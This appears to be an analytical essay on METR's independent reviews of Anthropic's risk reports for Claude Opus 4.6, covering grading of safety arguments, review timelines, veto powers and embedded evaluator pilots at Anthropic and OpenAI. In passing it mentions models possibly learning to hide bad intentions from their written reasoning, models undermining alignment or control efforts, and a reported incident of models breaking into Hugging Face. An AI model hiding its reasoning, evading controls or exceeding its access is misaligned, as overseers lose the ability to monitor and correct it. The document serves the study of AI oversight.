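METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". The accurate result was 15 people who ended up below 50% and one who did not directly answer. One person out of 16 makes little difference to the total, but Anthropic had treated a gap in its evidence as support for its conclusion. Its policy at the time of the release required it to count uncertainty against the model.

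METR raised the most important objection, that AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it. For example, models might write all the code, run every experiment and analyze the results while people still chose the overall direction. Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry cover models that "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" research, but the survey addressed only whether models could replace researchers. On acceleration, Anthropic had some early-stage plots suggesting steady progress, but said it had low confidence in them.

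By the autumn, when METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, this gap in the February argument had become one of the main questions about the company's risk. Reviewers who challenge an argument can therefore find a neglected hazard as well as weak evidence.

### How METR graded the argument

METR picked out the report's main claims and rated each one separately for information, rigor and agreement. The information rating covers whether Anthropic presented its evidence clearly, or left ambiguities that it could easily have cleared up. The rigor rating covers whether the reasoning supports the claim. The agreement rating covers whether METR believes the claim, and evidence from outside the report can count. These were its ratings for three of the claims, once it had allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make:

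| Anthropic's claim | Information | Rigor | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agrees |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Not applicable | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agrees |

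METR also graded each objection by how much it mattered to the main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant issue adds real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion. METR rated the survey's coarse scale, its doubts about staff's judgment and the missing discussion of acceleration as significant. It gave the same rating to Anthropic's failure to argue for its third step, that AI research is a good early indicator for other fields. It rated the small sample, the survey's wording and the selective follow-up as minor.

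A company could use the same grades for objections from its own staff. A researcher could say that a safety argument has a significant gap without claiming the model is dangerous, and a manager could accept that objection without stopping the release.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic had shown this. It based its judgment on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR wrote that with only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It would also have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the issues critical.

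In February, Anthropic could not have had evidence from months of public use, because it got that evidence by releasing the model. Months of use by a very large number of people are much better evidence than a few shuttle flights that lost foam and landed safely. But a company that depends on such evidence will not find out that a model is dangerous until after releasing it.

### Three months and a veto

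METR began the review on March 6, 2026, when Anthropic shared some nonpublic evidence. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and final versions on April 27, then published on May 8, three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. By then, Anthropic also had Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover. A review on this schedule can improve the next risk report, but it comes too late to affect the release of the model it covers.

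METR published two versions of its review. One assesses the report as Anthropic first wrote it, and the other allows for the expected corrections, including a clear statement about the missing survey answer. METR recommends reading the original. METR (2026) had done the same in March, when it reviewed a separate report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk. Publishing both versions is good practice because it lets a company fix a mistake without erasing the record that a reviewer found it.

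METR's nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic let Anthropic redact sensitive information, and because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic also had a general right to veto the review. It used neither power. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review appeared, but they could not have known whether Anthropic was hiding a trade secret or an embarrassing conclusion.

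### Publishing without consensus

Anthropic had tried this kind of review in 2025, on a report about the risk of sabotage by its earlier Claude Opus 4 model. An internal team and METR each reviewed drafts. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new.

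At least one dispute ended because Anthropic checked its facts again. METR had asked whether training might have taught the model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

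METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, in case the answers were misleading. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. When METR asked about internal dissent, Anthropic replied that nobody had reported a breach of its scaling policy related to sabotage.

Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism, and thought that more time and discussion could have resolved some of the remaining disagreements. They published the report with both reviews alongside it, "rather than delaying to await consensus". This was sensible, because waiting for consensus would have let any reviewer block the report by refusing to agree. But it was also an easy decision, since both sets of reviewers accepted that the risk was very low.

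### Who decides when the reviewer still disagrees

METR rated no issue critical in its review of the Opus 4.6 argument, so nobody has seen what Anthropic would do if METR rejected the conclusion of a risk report like this one. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can go ahead over an outside reviewer's objection. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested its own review of the August 2026 report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

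Nuclear regulators have much more power over a developer's safety argument than METR does. When Britain's ONR wanted better evidence for the AP1000's steel-concrete walls, Westinghouse had to satisfy it before getting approval. METR may inspect Anthropic's reasoning just as carefully, but Anthropic can reject the result without anyone's approval. METR can only try to persuade the company or disagree publicly.

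A company could give reviewers more influence without giving them the final say. For example, if a reviewer rates an issue critical, the company could promise to delay the release until the reviewer withdraws the issue or the board overrules it in writing. A reviewer might then exaggerate an issue to force a delay, but the board could check the rating against the written definitions. If a reviewer called the survey's small sample critical, the board could ask how a larger sample would have changed the conclusion.

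### Reviewers inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that they have company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require some redactions. METR had already published a report on four AI companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which none of them had a right to approve.

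Embedded reviewers can find problems earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because the incident happened much earlier in development. The same reasoning applies to safety arguments. If METR had been inside Anthropic in February, it could have asked for a "<1%" option before the survey went out, and could have read the messages to the five employees instead of summaries of them.

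Access also lets a reviewer compare what a company believes with what it tells the public. Brinsa reports that when Anthropic publicly put its August speedup below a factor of 2, its private estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", an objection nobody could have raised from the public report alone.

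Redactions limit how much readers can check. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it had removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate reason, especially if rapid progress is the danger. Readers can see roughly where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgment about the missing evidence.

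In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to find out how well the company's internal tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation. Transluce will therefore be looking for defeaters in the evidence itself, because a good score on tests that miss deception gives a safety argument very little support.

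Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the project in ways that might prevent a definite finding. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

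SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the whole arrangement. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties might have to step aside, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR published criticism of the Opus 4.6 survey, which is some evidence of independence. But it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in that case, and telling a company that its model is too dangerous to release would be a much harder test.

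The companies also have to decide what happens when a reviewer can't reach a conclusion. If OpenAI had to make the case that its models don't undermine its controls, Apollo's lack of access would be a defeater, and OpenAI would have to provide more access or make a weaker claim. If Apollo has to prove that the models do undermine the controls, OpenAI can restrict access and then point out that nobody found a problem.
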